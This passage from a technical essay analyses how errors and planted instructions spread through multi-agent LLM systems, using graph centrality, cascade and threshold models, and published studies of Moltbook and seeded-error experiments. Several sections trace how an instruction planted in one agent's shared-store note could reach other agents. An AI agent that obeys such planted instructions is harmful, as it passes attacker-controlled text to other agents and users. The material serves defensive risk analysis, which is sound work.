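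A simple chance figure such as 33% doesn't account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both answers were wrong in the same way, out of all the pairings of answers in which at least one was wrong. They then calculated the share expected by chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was.

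Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 4% of pairings and at least one would be wrong in 36%. Only pairings with at least one wrong answer count, so both would be wrong in about 11% of those. If other models that fail on these questions choose the same wrong answer half the time, the two models would be expected to share a wrong answer in about 5.6% of the pairings that count. If they actually share one in 20%, their score is (0.20 − 0.056)/(1 − 0.056), or about 0.15, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum.

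Tieman and Markou compared these scores with how similarly the models write. They measured similarity by compressing the models' answers to open-ended prompts, separately and together, because texts with a common structure take up less space when compressed together. The most similar pairs on this measure had an average score of 0.167, and the least similar had 0.086. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. Models that wrote less alike therefore tended to share fewer errors, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

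With that baseline, Tieman and Markou's method treats agreement on a wrong answer as part of chance if every model is prone to give that answer. This suits a test of whether two particular models are unusually alike. But the uncorrected figure is more useful to a firm that wants C to catch W's errors, because an error they share is a problem whether only those two models make it or every model does.

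All these studies tested models on fixed questions, without the tools, memory and instructions of a deployed agent. Those could make two agents on the same model less alike, or two agents on different models more alike. A firm can add an edge between two models, weighted by how often they fail together, but it should measure that rate on its own tasks.

### Separating a common cause from a coincidence

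When two agents that share a component fail on the same day, the component is only one possible cause. Both may have had a hard task, or one may have passed its error to the other.

Two agents on the same model can fail the same tasks because the tasks are hard, rather than because of the model. Suppose R and W each attempt the same 1,000 tasks on model X, and each fails 50. If their failures were unrelated, they would have about 2.5 failures in common, but they have 30. Suppose also that 100 of the tasks are hard, and each agent fails 45 of those and five of the rest. Difficulty alone would then make them both fail about 20 of the hard tasks (45% of 45% of 100), and only the remaining ten or so shared failures would need another explanation.

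To test whether sharing model X explains the joint failures, the firm could move W to model Y and rerun the same tasks, with no contact between the agents. If W still fails about 50 tasks but the joint failures drop from 30 to about 20, model X is a likely cause of the difference. The firm should repeat the runs several times, since a change of ten could be luck. If the joint failures stay at 30, the agents may share something else, such as a misleading instruction or a bad source, or the two models may have the same weakness.

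A real incident can't be rerun, but its timing can still help identify the cause. A tool update is a plausible cause if agents that installed it began failing soon afterward, similar agents without it kept working, and the failures stopped when somebody restored the old version. The case is weaker if agents without the update failed too. For an outage, the analyst should also check that each agent called the component while it was down and had no working fallback. A firm can identify these dependencies in advance by switching off a tool in a test system and recording which agents stop. The graph should not count an agent that keeps working normally among those that would fail, even if its configuration links it to the tool.

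## Ranking agents by centrality

A firm that can guard or test only a few of its agents has to choose which ones. Analysts often use centrality scores for this. Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, separated three ideas behind the scores then in use: how many neighbours a node has, how close it is to all the others, and how often it lies between them. Researchers have added many scores since, and an agent can rank first on one and last on another.

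### Four ways to score an agent

An agent's degree is the number of other agents it shares an edge with. Dividing this by *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of nodes, gives the share of possible neighbours it is connected to. In a directed graph, an agent's in-degree is the number of agents with an edge to it, and its out-degree is the number of agents it has an edge to. These measures count only direct connections. If an agent sends the same text to every agent it has an edge to, its out-degree is the number of agents that can receive the text directly.

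Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. For each pair of other agents *s* and *t*, let σ(*s*,*t*) be the number of shortest paths between them, and σ(*s*,*t*|*v*) the number of those that pass through *v*. The betweenness of *v* is the sum over all pairs of

σ(*s*,*t*|*v*)/σ(*s*,*t*)

If a pair of agents has two shortest paths between them and only one passes through *v*, the pair adds one half to *v*'s betweenness score. The score suits an object, such as a parcel, that goes from one sender to one recipient by the shortest route. It also counts every pair equally, as if all pairs exchanged the same amount.

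PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages, imagines a walker that moves along the edges. At each step the walker follows an outgoing edge with probability *d*, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random agent. An agent's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

PR(*i*) = (1 − *d*)/*n* + *d* × Σ PR(*j*) *w*(*j*,*i*)/*s*(*j*)

The sum runs over the agents *j* with an edge to *i*, where *w*(*j*,*i*) is the weight of that edge and *s*(*j*) is the total weight of *j*'s outgoing edges. When the walker reaches an agent with no outgoing edges, it always jumps to a random agent, which adds the same small amount to every score.

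Centrality scores depend on how edges are weighted. Price and colleagues weight edges by the number of comments, whereas the formula Li and colleagues give divides an agent's score equally among the agents it has edges to. If A comments 49 times on B's posts and once on C's, B gets 98% of the score A passes on when edges are weighted by comments and 50% when the score is divided equally.

Hub and authority scores come in pairs. An agent's authority score adds up the hub scores of the agents with edges to it, and its hub score adds up the authority scores of the agents its edges lead to. If **A** is the table of edge weights from each agent to each other agent, the calculation repeats two steps:

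**a** = **A**ᵀ**h**, then **h** = **A****a**

The HITS algorithm gives each agent a hub score and an authority score. It starts every score at 1, then repeatedly updates the scores and rescales each set to add up to 1 until they settle. On a forum, hubs are agents that comment on many authorities, and authorities are authors who attract comments from many hubs. The scores count each edge as an endorsement and don't measure how anything moves through the graph.

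The four methods give these results for the message graph of the six-agent system. Degree and betweenness treat edges as undirected here, while the other scores use edge direction.

| Agent | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Hub | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 4 | 9 | 0.359 | 1 | 0 |
| M | 2 | 4 | 0.123 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.151 | 0 | 0 |
| R, W and C (each) | 1 | 0 | 0.123 | 0 | 0.25 |

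The five agents other than O form ten pairs. Only M and B can reach each other without O, so O lies between the other nine pairs. M lies between B and each of the other four agents. B ranks second by PageRank, although it only receives jobs, because M's only outgoing edge leads to B, so M passes its whole score to B.

O's authority score is zero even though three agents send it messages. O leads in the first round of the calculation, by 3 to 1 over each of R, W, C and M. But those four all receive messages from O, the strongest hub, so their authority scores and O's hub score keep raising each other. They overtake O in the fifth round, and O's authority score then shrinks towards zero. Hub and authority scores tend to concentrate in one heavily connected part of a graph in this way, and agents elsewhere may score close to zero however many edges they have.

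### What moves along the edges?

Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and network flow*, classifies flows by the routes they can take and how they pass from node to node. A flow may keep to shortest paths or wander, even returning to nodes it has already visited. The item that flows may leave the sender, or it may be copied to one neighbour at a time or to many at once. Borgatti finds that the standard centrality formulas are fully valid only for the kind of flow they were designed for, and that the most popular ones don't suit most of the flows researchers study.

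When M writes a note in the store, four agents can read it at the same time and M still has it. Betweenness is suited to a single item moving along a single path, so it is a poor guide to what that note could do. In the graph for planted instructions, which combines messages and store notes, O lies on the shortest directed paths between 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of other agents, and M on those between only four. An analyst who relied on betweenness would therefore guard O first, but shutting down O would not protect R, W, C or B from an instruction that starts in one of M's notes, because all four can read the note directly.

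Betweenness also counts only shortest paths. In this graph, the shortest path from M to W runs through the store. If the firm blocks W from reading the store, R can still read the note and repeat the instruction in its reply to O, and O can pass it to W in a task. Before the block, this route added nothing to any agent's betweenness because the path through the store was shorter.

Even people who are trying to take the shortest path often miss it. *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by empirical flow data* (Bockholt and Zweig, 2021) describes a game in which players try to click through Wikipedia from one article to another in as few steps as possible. The shortest paths from "Train" to "Apple" take three clicks. None of the five recorded players found one, and all five went through "Food", which isn't on any shortest path. This pair of articles would therefore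 add nothing to the betweenness score of "Food".

According to Borgatti, a centrality score is best understood as a prediction about a node under some model of flow. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* (2006) reduces his account to how often traffic passes through a node and how long it takes to arrive. A firm needs to know the frequency to decide where to install a filter, and the arrival time to decide which agents to update before a malicious instruction it has found reaches them.

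### Six agents, three rankings

Changing the edge rule changes the six-agent ranking even if the score stays the same. These figures ignore direction.

| Edge | O's degree | O's betweenness | M's degree | M's betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 4 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Read-after-write, through the store | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Common model | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With store edges, O is isolated, and M lies between all six pairs of its readers if edge direction is ignored. If direction is counted, M's betweenness is zero, because nobody writes to M through the store and so no path passes through M. PageRank puts M joint last with O, at 0.146 against 0.177 for each reader, because PageRank scores depend on incoming edges and M has none. If the analyst reverses the edges, M comes first with 0.468. PageRank can therefore help find an agent whose text reaches many others, but only on a graph whose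 edges run from reader to writer.

With common-model edges, every agent has a betweenness of zero. O, R, W and C are all connected to one another, and the only other edge joins M and B, so no shortest path passes through a third agent. O, R, W and C each have a degree of 3 because each shares its model with three others. Model X stands out only if the analyst draws it as a node. It then has a degree of 4 and lies between six pairs of agents, while model Y lies between one pair. A ranking of agents alone cannot identify X as the model whose failure would stop four of them.

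### Measuring how far two rankings agree

The simplest way to compare two rankings is to count the agents that appear in the top *k* of both. This count needs a baseline, because even two unrelated rankings of *n* agents have an average of *k*²/*n* agents in common in their top *k*. For the top 10 of 1,000 agents, that is 0.1.

Rank correlation compares whole rankings. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank, gives tied agents the average of the places they occupy, and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Without ties it equals

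1 − 6Σ*D*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *D* is the difference between an agent's two ranks.

The six-agent system needs the longer calculation because it has ties. By degree in the message graph, O ranks first, M ranks second, and R, W, C and B tie for third to sixth, at 4.5 each. In the store graph, M ranks first, the four readers tie for second to fifth, at 3.5 each, and O ranks sixth. The average rank is 3.5 in both graphs. The correlation uses the product of each agent's two distances from that average. O is 2.5 above average in the message graph and 2.5 below it in the store graph, which gives −6.25. M is 1.5 above average in the first and 2.5 above in the second, which gives 3.75. The other agents are exactly average in the store graph, so their products are zero. The products add up to −2.5, and dividing by 12.5, the sum of squared distances from the average in each ranking, gives a correlation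 of −0.2.

In the message graph, degree and betweenness put the agents in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Degree and PageRank have a rank correlation of 0.5, mainly because M and B swap places. In this small system, the edge rule affects the ranking more than the choice between these scores does.

Two rankings can be highly correlated even if they disagree completely about the top agents. Suppose two rankings of 1,000 agents are identical except that the agents in places 1 to 10 swap with those in places 101 to 110. The rank correlation is about 0.999, yet the two top tens have no agent in common. A firm that will guard only ten agents should check how many agents the top tens share before it looks at the correlation.

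### The most central agents on Moltbook

Price and colleagues ranked Moltbook agents in their co-participation graph of shared submolts, keeping only agents that had posted in at least two. Four agents are in the top ten by both degree and betweenness: Clawshi, ZopAI, ApifyAI and AtlasGT. Price and colleagues conclude that having many connections and bridging groups are related but not identical, which seems right. If the ranking covers the 1,191 agents that posted in more than one submolt, two unrelated top-ten lists would share 0.08 names on average, so four is far more than chance would produce. But six names on each list are missing from the other.

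The ranking by degree means very little, because the agent in tenth place has 98% of the degree of the agent in first. Betweenness separates the agents much more. CooperK_bot comes first, NIMBUSMODULERUST45 has less than half of CooperK_bot's score, and the tenth agent has less than 8% of it. The paper is inconsistent about whether the weakest edges were still in the graph when these rankings were computed, and removing them could change either list.

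Price and colleagues suggest that the top two agents "uniquely mediate" the flow of information between communities. A co-participation graph can't show that, since an edge doesn't mean that either agent read the other's posts. The two agents may have posted both in m/general and in small submolts that few other m/general posters used. Every shortest path into those submolts would then run through these two agents, even if they passed no information between communities.

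In the comment graph, the top 20 hubs and the top 20 authorities have no agent in common. Price and colleagues take this as confirmation that commenting and attracting comments are separate roles. But with 14,067 agents, the two lists would share only 0.03 agents on average if hub and authority scores were unrelated, so they would usually have no overlap.

The full set of scores is better evidence that agents specialise, because almost no agent has similar hub and authority scores. But much of that difference may reflect how little most accounts did. 46.3% of accounts acted only once, and a single post or comment cannot earn both scores. Analysing only the 4,032 accounts that both posted and commented would be a fairer test.

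The account eudaemon_0 is a counterexample, at least by degree, since it received comments from 423 agents and commented on posts by 401. It ranks first by PageRank and third as an authority, but isn't among the top 20 hubs.

Its authority score is also surprisingly low. Senator_Tommy received comments from 288 agents, about a third fewer, yet its authority score is more than six times as high (0.0462 against 0.0070), probably because a few prolific commenters dominate the calculation. The account KirillBorovkov has 23.6% of the total hub score, and the top three hubs together have 38%. Repeated comments also increase an edge's weight, so a few very active accounts could have lifted Senator_Tommy far above authors with wider audiences.

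Unlike the authority score, PageRank gives little weight to each comment from a prolific commenter. It divides a commenter's score among everyone that commenter responds to, so one more comment from a prolific commenter adds almost nothing to the recipient's score. This division probably explains why the authority and PageRank lists share only five of their top 20 names, although both scores depend on incoming comments. It also makes PageRank the safer choice on a forum with many automated commenters. In *MoltGraph*'s data, KirillBorovkov wrote 1,494 comments and no posts.

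Counting activity gives another ranking. *MoltGraph* ranks the ten agents that posted and commented the most and the ten whose posts drew the most comments, and no agent appears on both lists. The busiest, cybercentry, posted or commented more than 2,600 times, while eudaemon_0 drew 3,191 comments with only three posts. Platform operators should use the first list if they are worried about server load, but start with the second if they are worried about a false claim reaching a large audience.

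### Who is in the top 1%?

*MoltGraph* also measures how concentrated centrality is by dividing the total score of the top 1% of nodes by the total score of all nodes.

| View of the data | Top 1%'s share of betweenness | Top 1%'s share of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Agent–agent coordination | 45.76% | 12.34% |
| Agent–post | 58.30% | 10.01% |
| Submolt interaction | 65.32% | 8.77% |

*MoltGraph* interprets these figures as evidence that a very small set of agents holds the positions that connect the platform. This interpretation holds only if the nodes in every row are agents, which is clear only for the first row. The coordination graph links agents that engaged with the same post or comment during a burst of activity, by default at least five agents within ten minutes. If the graph includes all 11,874 agents, the top 1% is about 119 agents.

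*MoltGraph* doesn't define the nodes of its agent–post view, but its published statistics show that the edges can't simply join agents to posts. Such a graph has no triangles, so its clustering would be zero, but the paper reports 0.62. The reported average degree of 176 is also far too high, since 158,924 engagement edges among about 69,000 agents and posts would give an average of at most 4.6. The view must therefore join agents that share posts, join posts that share agents, or use some other kind of edge. If it joins posts, the top 1% consists of posts rather than agents.

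The submolt view has the same problem. If its nodes are the 870 submolts, the top 1% is about nine submolts, and the 65.32% doesn't describe agents. We can't read the rise from 45.76% to 65.32% as a change in how much power a few agents have until we know what the nodes are.

The results for eigenvector centrality, which scores a node by the scores of its neighbours, also contain an error. *MoltGraph* gives the top 1% of nodes a 0.00 share of the total score in the agent–post view. The highest-scoring 1% must have at least 1% of the total, so either the figure is wrong or the 1% was chosen in some other way.

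Betweenness is usually more concentrated than degree, even in ordinary networks, because an agent scores zero if its neighbours all have edges to one another. In the six-agent message graph, O has 69% of the total betweenness and 40% of the total degree. The gap between 45.76% and 12.34% is therefore weak evidence that Moltbook is unusual. Comparing Moltbook with shuffled graphs would show how much of the concentration follows from the degrees alone.

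### If the scores agree anyway

There is good evidence that centrality scores tend to correlate, and an analyst might reasonably conclude that it hardly matters which one a firm uses. Price and colleagues found a correlation of 0.798 between PageRank and in-degree. Bockholt and Zweig used four datasets of real movement through networks to replace the assumptions behind betweenness and closeness, one at a time, with observed behavior. For example, they used the real amount of traffic between each pair of nodes instead of an equal amount. The overall rankings changed little in nearly all of their tests.

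However, Bockholt and Zweig found that some individual nodes, including some near the top, moved a long way in the rankings. The correlation of 0.798 is consistent with this, since its square is 0.64, which means that in-degree accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation in PageRank. A firm that wants to divide 1,000 agents into a busy half and a quiet half can probably use any sensible score. But if it wants to put just one agent behind a filter, which agent it picks may depend on the score it uses.

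Whether centrality measures agree also depends on the shape of the graph. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* cites Freeman's observation that degree, closeness and betweenness all reach their maximum at the centre of a star. The six-agent message graph is close to a star, which is why degree and betweenness agree, and many firms' systems with one orchestrator will look similar. The paper also argues that scores based on an agent's closeness to others are easiest to interpret when a network has a single core and no distinct subgroups. In a network of separate groups, an agent with few neighbours may be the only link between two of them, so it can have low degree and high betweenness.

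Degree, betweenness, PageRank and the hub score all rank O first in the message graph, and would do so whatever M wrote in the store. Their agreement doesn't justify the edge rule, because all four are computed from the same edges.

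## Estimating how far a failure spreads

A centrality score ranks an agent but does not show how many others a failure in that agent would reach. To estimate that number, an analyst needs a model of how a failure passes along an edge.

In the independent cascade model, one agent starts with the failure, such as accepting a false claim. It has one chance to pass the claim along each of its outgoing edges, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Every agent that accepts the claim then does the same. The process ends when no new agent accepts the claim. The spread from a starting agent is the expected number of other agents that accept the claim.

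An analyst can estimate the spread in a large graph by simulation. A program keeps each edge with probability *p*, counts the agents that the starting agent can still reach, and averages the count over thousands of runs. With six agents, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### Six agents at even odds

Suppose every edge in the six-agent system transmits with probability 0.5.

| Edges | Spread from M | Spread from O |
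|---|---|---|
| Messages, directed | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Messages, ignoring direction | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Store | 2.0 | 0 |
| Messages and store, directed | 3.16 | 2.75 |

M sends messages only to B, so its spread by directed message is 0.5. Ignoring direction more than triples this figure, because M's claim can then reach O, and through O reach R, W and C, even though M never sends O anything. Four agents read what M writes to the store, and each has an even chance of accepting the claim.

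When both layers are in the graph, B hears from M twice, through a job and through a note, and accepts with probability 0.75. R, W and C each have a 0.25 probability of accepting the note and then convincing O. All three fail to convince O with probability 0.75³, or 0.42, so O accepts with probability 0.58. O can then persuade agents that rejected the note, which raises the probability that each of R, W and C accepts from 0.5 to 0.61. The expected number of these five agents that accept is therefore 0.75 + 0.58 + 3 × 0.61, or 3.16.

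Adding the store to the graph therefore changes the most dangerous starting point from O to M. M also leads when *p* is 0.2 (1.11 against 0.97) and 0.9 (4.94 against 4.73), so this result doesn't depend on even odds. The size of the spread depends heavily on *p*, so an analyst who has only guessed *p* should trust the ranking more than the totals.

Counting two edges from M to B assumes that B decides independently at each contact whether to trust M. If B either always trusts M or never does, the second contact adds nothing, and the analyst should merge the edges. The spread is then 2.91 from M and 2.63 from O.

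Adding up the spread through each layer doesn't give the right answer either. M's spread is 0.5 by message and 2.0 through the store, which adds up to 2.5, but the correct figure is 3.16. The sum leaves out routes that use both layers, such as when R reads a note in the store and repeats it in a message to O.

*The multi-layer network nature of systemic risk* (Poledna, Molina-Borboa and colleagues, 2015) found a similar effect among Mexican banks from 2007 to 2013. The banks were exposed to one another through credit, derivatives, foreign exchange and securities, and each kind of exposure formed one layer of the network. An estimate based on a single layer understated the total systemic risk by up to 90%, and the risks of the four separate layers added up to less than the total. In the six-agent system, the message layer alone understates M's spread by 84%.

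The precedent supports combining layers, but the 90% figure doesn't apply to agents. A bank that lends to a failed bank loses money whether or not it notices, and the amount at stake is in the contract. An agent that reads a false claim, however, may reject it.

### When one source is not enough

The threshold model suits cases where agents change because others have. Each agent changes once a certain number or share of its sources have changed.

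In the combined graph, R, W and C each have two sources, M and O. O has three sources, while B and M have one each. If an agent changes when at least half its sources have changed, a change that starts with M spreads to R, W, C and B, and from there to O, so it reaches every agent. If each agent instead needs two changed sources, a change that starts with M does not spread. If the change starts with both M and O, R, W and C change but B does not, because only M writes to B.

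In the cascade model, each additional source gives an agent another chance of accepting the claim, so a well-connected agent is easier to reach. But in a threshold model based on shares, an agent accepts the claim only once a large enough share of its sources have, so adding sources that haven't accepted it makes the agent harder to reach. A firm that wants C to check a claim against two sources is relying on a threshold, which offers weak protection if both sources got the claim from M.

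### When spread grows and when it dies out

On a platform with thousands of agents, a new false claim tends to multiply if each agent that repeats it leads, on average, more than one other agent to repeat it.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, work this out for agents in four states. An agent may not have received the claim, may have received it without repeating it, may be repeating it as true, or may have rejected it and still have the correction available. An agent that loses the correction can become exposed again. If all agents behave alike and each edge carries the same exposure, the growth factor is

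*R* = *q* × τ × λ

Here *q* is the probability that exposure leads an agent to repeat the claim, allowing for agents that already have the correction. τ is the total exposure that an agent passes along one edge before it drops the claim. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of edges, which measures how quickly the number of routes grows with route length. If every agent has *k* neighbours, λ equals *k*. A new claim tends to die out if *R* is below 1 and to grow at first if it is above 1.

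For the six-agent system, *p* can stand in for *q* × τ. In the message graph, O sends to three agents that reply, so the number of routes triples every two steps. The average growth per step, λ, is therefore √3, or 1.73, and *R* is 0.87 when *p* is 0.5. Adding the store edges raises λ to 2.10 and *R* to 1.05. The combined graph exceeds the threshold of *R* = 1, although neither layer does so alone. With so few agents, however, the threshold means little, because λ also counts routes back to agents that already have the claim.

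Whether extra links make spread more likely depends on what limits the sender. If each link carries a fixed amount of exposure, *R* rises with every link. But Niu and colleagues show that if each sender divides a fixed budget among its recipients, *R* is the same for every graph in which each agent has at least one recipient. An agent that can send only ten messages an hour roughly fits the fixed-budget case, but a note in a shared store doesn't, because M does no extra work when a fifth agent reads it.

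Extra links also help, since agents can compare more answers. Niu and colleagues illustrate this with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. By majority vote, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With τ at 0.12 and a third of exposed agents repeating a false claim, *R* stays below 1 for up to 24 neighbours, so graphs with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent meet both requirements. If two-thirds repeat the claim, no graph does. The figure of 16 holds only if agents' mistakes are unrelated. The studies of correlated errors found that language models often make related mistakes, so real agents would need more neighbours to reach 90%, and might never reach it.

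The threshold at *R* = 1 is also not sharp. Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations with 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents repeated the claim. When a third of exposed agents repeated it, increasing the number of neighbours from 16 to 30 raised *R* from 0.64 to 1.20 and the share of runs with an outbreak from 4.6% to 19.6%, so most runs above the threshold had no outbreak and a few below it did. When the sender budget was fixed and *R* stayed at 1.2, the share still ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% depending on the number of neighbours.

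### Spread between real models

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of xAI's Grok 4.3. They gave one copy an error on each of 36 invented tasks with two possible answers, and counted how many of its neighbours adopted the error.

| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error, on average | Share of the other five agents reached in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 20.0% |
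| 4 | 1.333 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33.3% |

In each of the three graphs, a third of exposed neighbours adopted the error, so direct spread rose in proportion to the number of neighbours. The last column comes from only 12 tasks, which Niu and colleagues let run until the spread was complete. In those tasks, the final reach was the same with four neighbours as with five. The experiment is good evidence that links increase direct exposure, but it is too small to establish how final reach depends on the graph.

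Another possible explanation for the constant one-third is that six copies of one model, given the same message, respond alike. If all the neighbours adopted the error on 12 tasks and none did on the other 24, the average would be the same as if each had decided independently. But with five neighbours, the chance that all of them adopt the error would be one in three, compared with about 0.4% if they decided independently. An analyst who uses the cascade model for agents running on the same model should therefore check how often they fail together, as well as the average.

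Other experiments measure the effect on the final answer instead of counting the agents reached. Niu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues, who planted right and wrong outputs in single agents and recorded the effect on the group's decision. Moderately sparse graphs could suppress errors and still let useful information through. The two measures can give different results, since an error may reach most of a group without changing its final answer.

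The name of a topology may not reflect all of its edges. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) seeded an error in one agent of several systems, which it classed as chains, stars or meshes. In one of the chains, later agents could see all earlier output, not just their immediate predecessor's. In the cascade model, if each edge has an even chance of passing on an error, an error in the first agent of a four-agent chain reaches 0.88 others on average when each agent sees only its predecessor's work, and 1.86 when each sees all earlier work.

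### Measuring each agent's response

Using a single *p* for every agent ignores the difference between a careful checker and a careless writer. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, instead estimate how each agent responds to errors. They run the same question twice with the same settings, once with a planted error. A separate language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed for four kinds of error: factual mistakes, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevance.

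Their method, REPA, uses these scores to estimate how much a change in an agent's input changes its output. It multiplies the effects along each path, then adds the results across paths. Suppose M's note contains an error scored at 0.4, and the outputs of R and O each change by half as much as their inputs. Along the path from M through R to O, the predicted change is 0.2 in R's output and 0.1 in O's. A good checker would have a multiplier close to zero.

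The multipliers are never negative, so an extra faulty source cannot lower the predicted error. In practice, though, two wrong sources that contradict each other may alert an agent to the problem.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six kinds of workflow, including sequential work, voting, debate and hierarchies. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. REPA therefore put the test conditions in roughly the right order, but the correlation does not show that it predicted how often the final answer would be wrong. Yu and colleagues also distinguish its scores from failure probabilities.

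They also used REPA to choose which agent should receive retrieved documents as extra evidence. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points compared with no retrieval, using 16% more tokens. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right agent from the benefit of having the documents.

### The order of events

All the six-agent figures so far ignore time. Suppose R and W read the store in the morning, M adds a false note at noon, and C and B read the store in the afternoon. R and W still have edges from M because they read its earlier, harmless notes. But the false note can reach only C and B, so the spread through the store falls from 2.0 to 1.0.

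The change also makes O the most dangerous starting point again, although the agents and the edges are the same. If the messages come late enough to carry the false claim, M's spread in the combined graph falls from 3.16 to 1.75, while O's falls only from 2.75 to 2.5.

A time-respecting path is one whose edges occur in an order that lets something travel along it. If B writes to C at 9:00 and A writes to B at 10:00, the graph for the day has a path from A to C, but nothing A wrote could have reached C along it. If each edge occurs once, at a random time, a path with two edges is in the right order half the time, and a path with three edges one time in six. A graph without times therefore exaggerates spread, especially along long paths, though repeated contact between agents reduces this error.

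Dividing the records into short windows creates the opposite error. If A writes to B at 9:50 and B writes to C at 10:10, no hourly graph contains the whole path. Keeping the exact times and following the events forward from the start of the failure is safer. The analyst also has to decide how long an agent can hold a claim before passing it on. A claim that exists only in R's working context lasts until the run ends, but one in R's memory may resurface weeks later.

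Time order matters a lot on Moltbook because many accounts were active only briefly. Price and colleagues report a median lifespan of 2.48 minutes, measured from an account's first recorded post or comment to its last. A graph of all twelve days can include a path through an account that posted for two minutes in January and received its only comment in February.

Nearly half the accounts acted only once and so have a lifespan of zero, which pulls the median down to 2.48 minutes. Of the accounts that acted more than once, about three-quarters lasted at least an hour.

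The measured lifespans are probably also too short, because they leave out reading, voting and replies to comments, and because collection ended soon after some accounts joined. A post stays readable after its author leaves, so brief activity limits an account's ability to receive and repeat a claim more than its ability to start one.

### The Dynamic Interaction Graph

A graph can keep the order of events by giving an agent a new node every time it runs. *DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this in its Dynamic Interaction Graph (DIG), which has one kind of node for an agent's activations and another for events, such as messages. An edge runs from an activation to each event it produces, and from an event to each activation it triggers. If agent R runs at 9:05 and again at 9:20, it has two nodes, and a message that arrives at 9:15 can lead only to the second.

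Each edge into an activation also has a label that records whether the agent used, delayed, forwarded or discarded the event. These labels remove some false routes, since a message that R discarded is not evidence that R passed anything on.

DIG misses some of the ways a failure can spread. Its edges join only activations and events, so no edge links one activation of an agent to the next. If O learns a false claim in one activation, stores it in memory and repeats it in a later activation triggered by a different message, DIG shows no path between the two activations. It also misses spread through notes in a shared store unless the system records each read as an event. An analyst could add edges for both.

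Yang and colleagues use DIG to find and repair faults while agents are working. For example, if an agent submits a final answer before the task is finished, the system returns it with a list of what remains. On a task with dependent stages, four equally capable agents had an average error (the share of work missing or duplicated) of 0.50 without repairs and 0.28 with them. Results varied widely across the ten runs of each version, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

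On a simpler counting task, repairs reduced the average error in seven of eight settings, and in the eighth it was already zero. The gains were small in some of the hardest cases. With six agents and a heavy load, for example, the error fell from 0.85 to 0.775. Yang and colleagues detect faults from the pattern of interaction, not from what the messages mean. This works for lost or repeated tasks, but a false claim that every agent accepts promptly would look like successful cooperation.

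### Removing accounts from Moltbook

Sodano and colleagues studied a different kind of failure by deleting accounts from their Moltbook comment graph. They ignored edge direction and measured the largest group of accounts that remained connected. The table gives its size as a share of the original.

| Order of removal | 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed | 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 99% | 94% | 86% | 78% |
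| Most incoming edges first | 98% | 73% | 64% | 49% |
| Most outgoing edges first | 75% | 59% | 45% | 15% |

Removing 20% of accounts at random hardly broke up the graph. The largest group kept 78% of its original size, close to the maximum possible of about 80%. By contrast, removing the 1% of accounts with the most outgoing edges (about 400) cut roughly 9,600 others off from the largest group.

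Sodano and colleagues conclude that agents that comment widely are crucial to holding the network together. This is true of the graph, but many posters may have been in its largest connected group only because an automated agent once commented on their posts. If that agent was a script that didn't read any posts, removing it would break up the graph without stopping any flow of information.

The experiment showed that the comment graph breaks apart, but it didn't measure a cascade. It removed accounts only from the graph, and on Moltbook itself the remaining agents might have found other posts to comment on. It also didn't follow a claim from one agent to another. If the harm is a planted instruction, a graph that breaks apart easily may even help, since removing a few accounts could contain the instruction.

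The size of the largest connected group is also a poor measure of how far information could travel. Sodano and colleagues infer that information could spread across the whole network because this group held 99.9% of accounts. But two accounts belong to the group if the same agent commented on both, even when no directed path joins them. Only 33.5% of accounts were in the largest set whose members could all reach one another along directed edges, and some of those paths would have interactions in the wrong time order to carry information.

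An analyst could estimate how removing the busiest accounts affects spread by running a cascade with and without them on time-ordered edges from authors to their readers. The difference would still depend on the chosen *p*, but the cascade would model the relevant process.

### Risk scores with chosen penalties

A firm may prefer a simple score to a simulation. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes such a score for financial institutions. In the paper's graph, an edge runs from each agent to the agents that use its output. Each agent starts with a risk score based on the harm it could do, its autonomy and its tools. The agent then receives 15 points for each upstream agent that has failed a test and 5 for each upstream agent that the system has blocked as a precaution.

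In their example, a trade-execution agent called AG-01 fails. AG-05 depends on it, AG-10 depends on AG-05, and AG-15 depends on AG-10.

| Agent | Steps from AG-01 | Own score | Penalty | Total | Chance of being reached if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-05 | 1 | 20.0 | 15 | 35.0 | 0.5 |
| AG-10 | 2 | 16.4 | 20 | 36.4 | 0.25 |
| AG-15 | 3 | 4.8 | 25 | 29.8 | 0.125 |

The penalty rises with distance from the failure because agents further away have more blocked agents upstream. The cascade model gives the opposite order because the error can stop at each step. Rising penalties would make sense if errors usually grew as agents built on them, but Narayanan and Nagaraj don't measure that.

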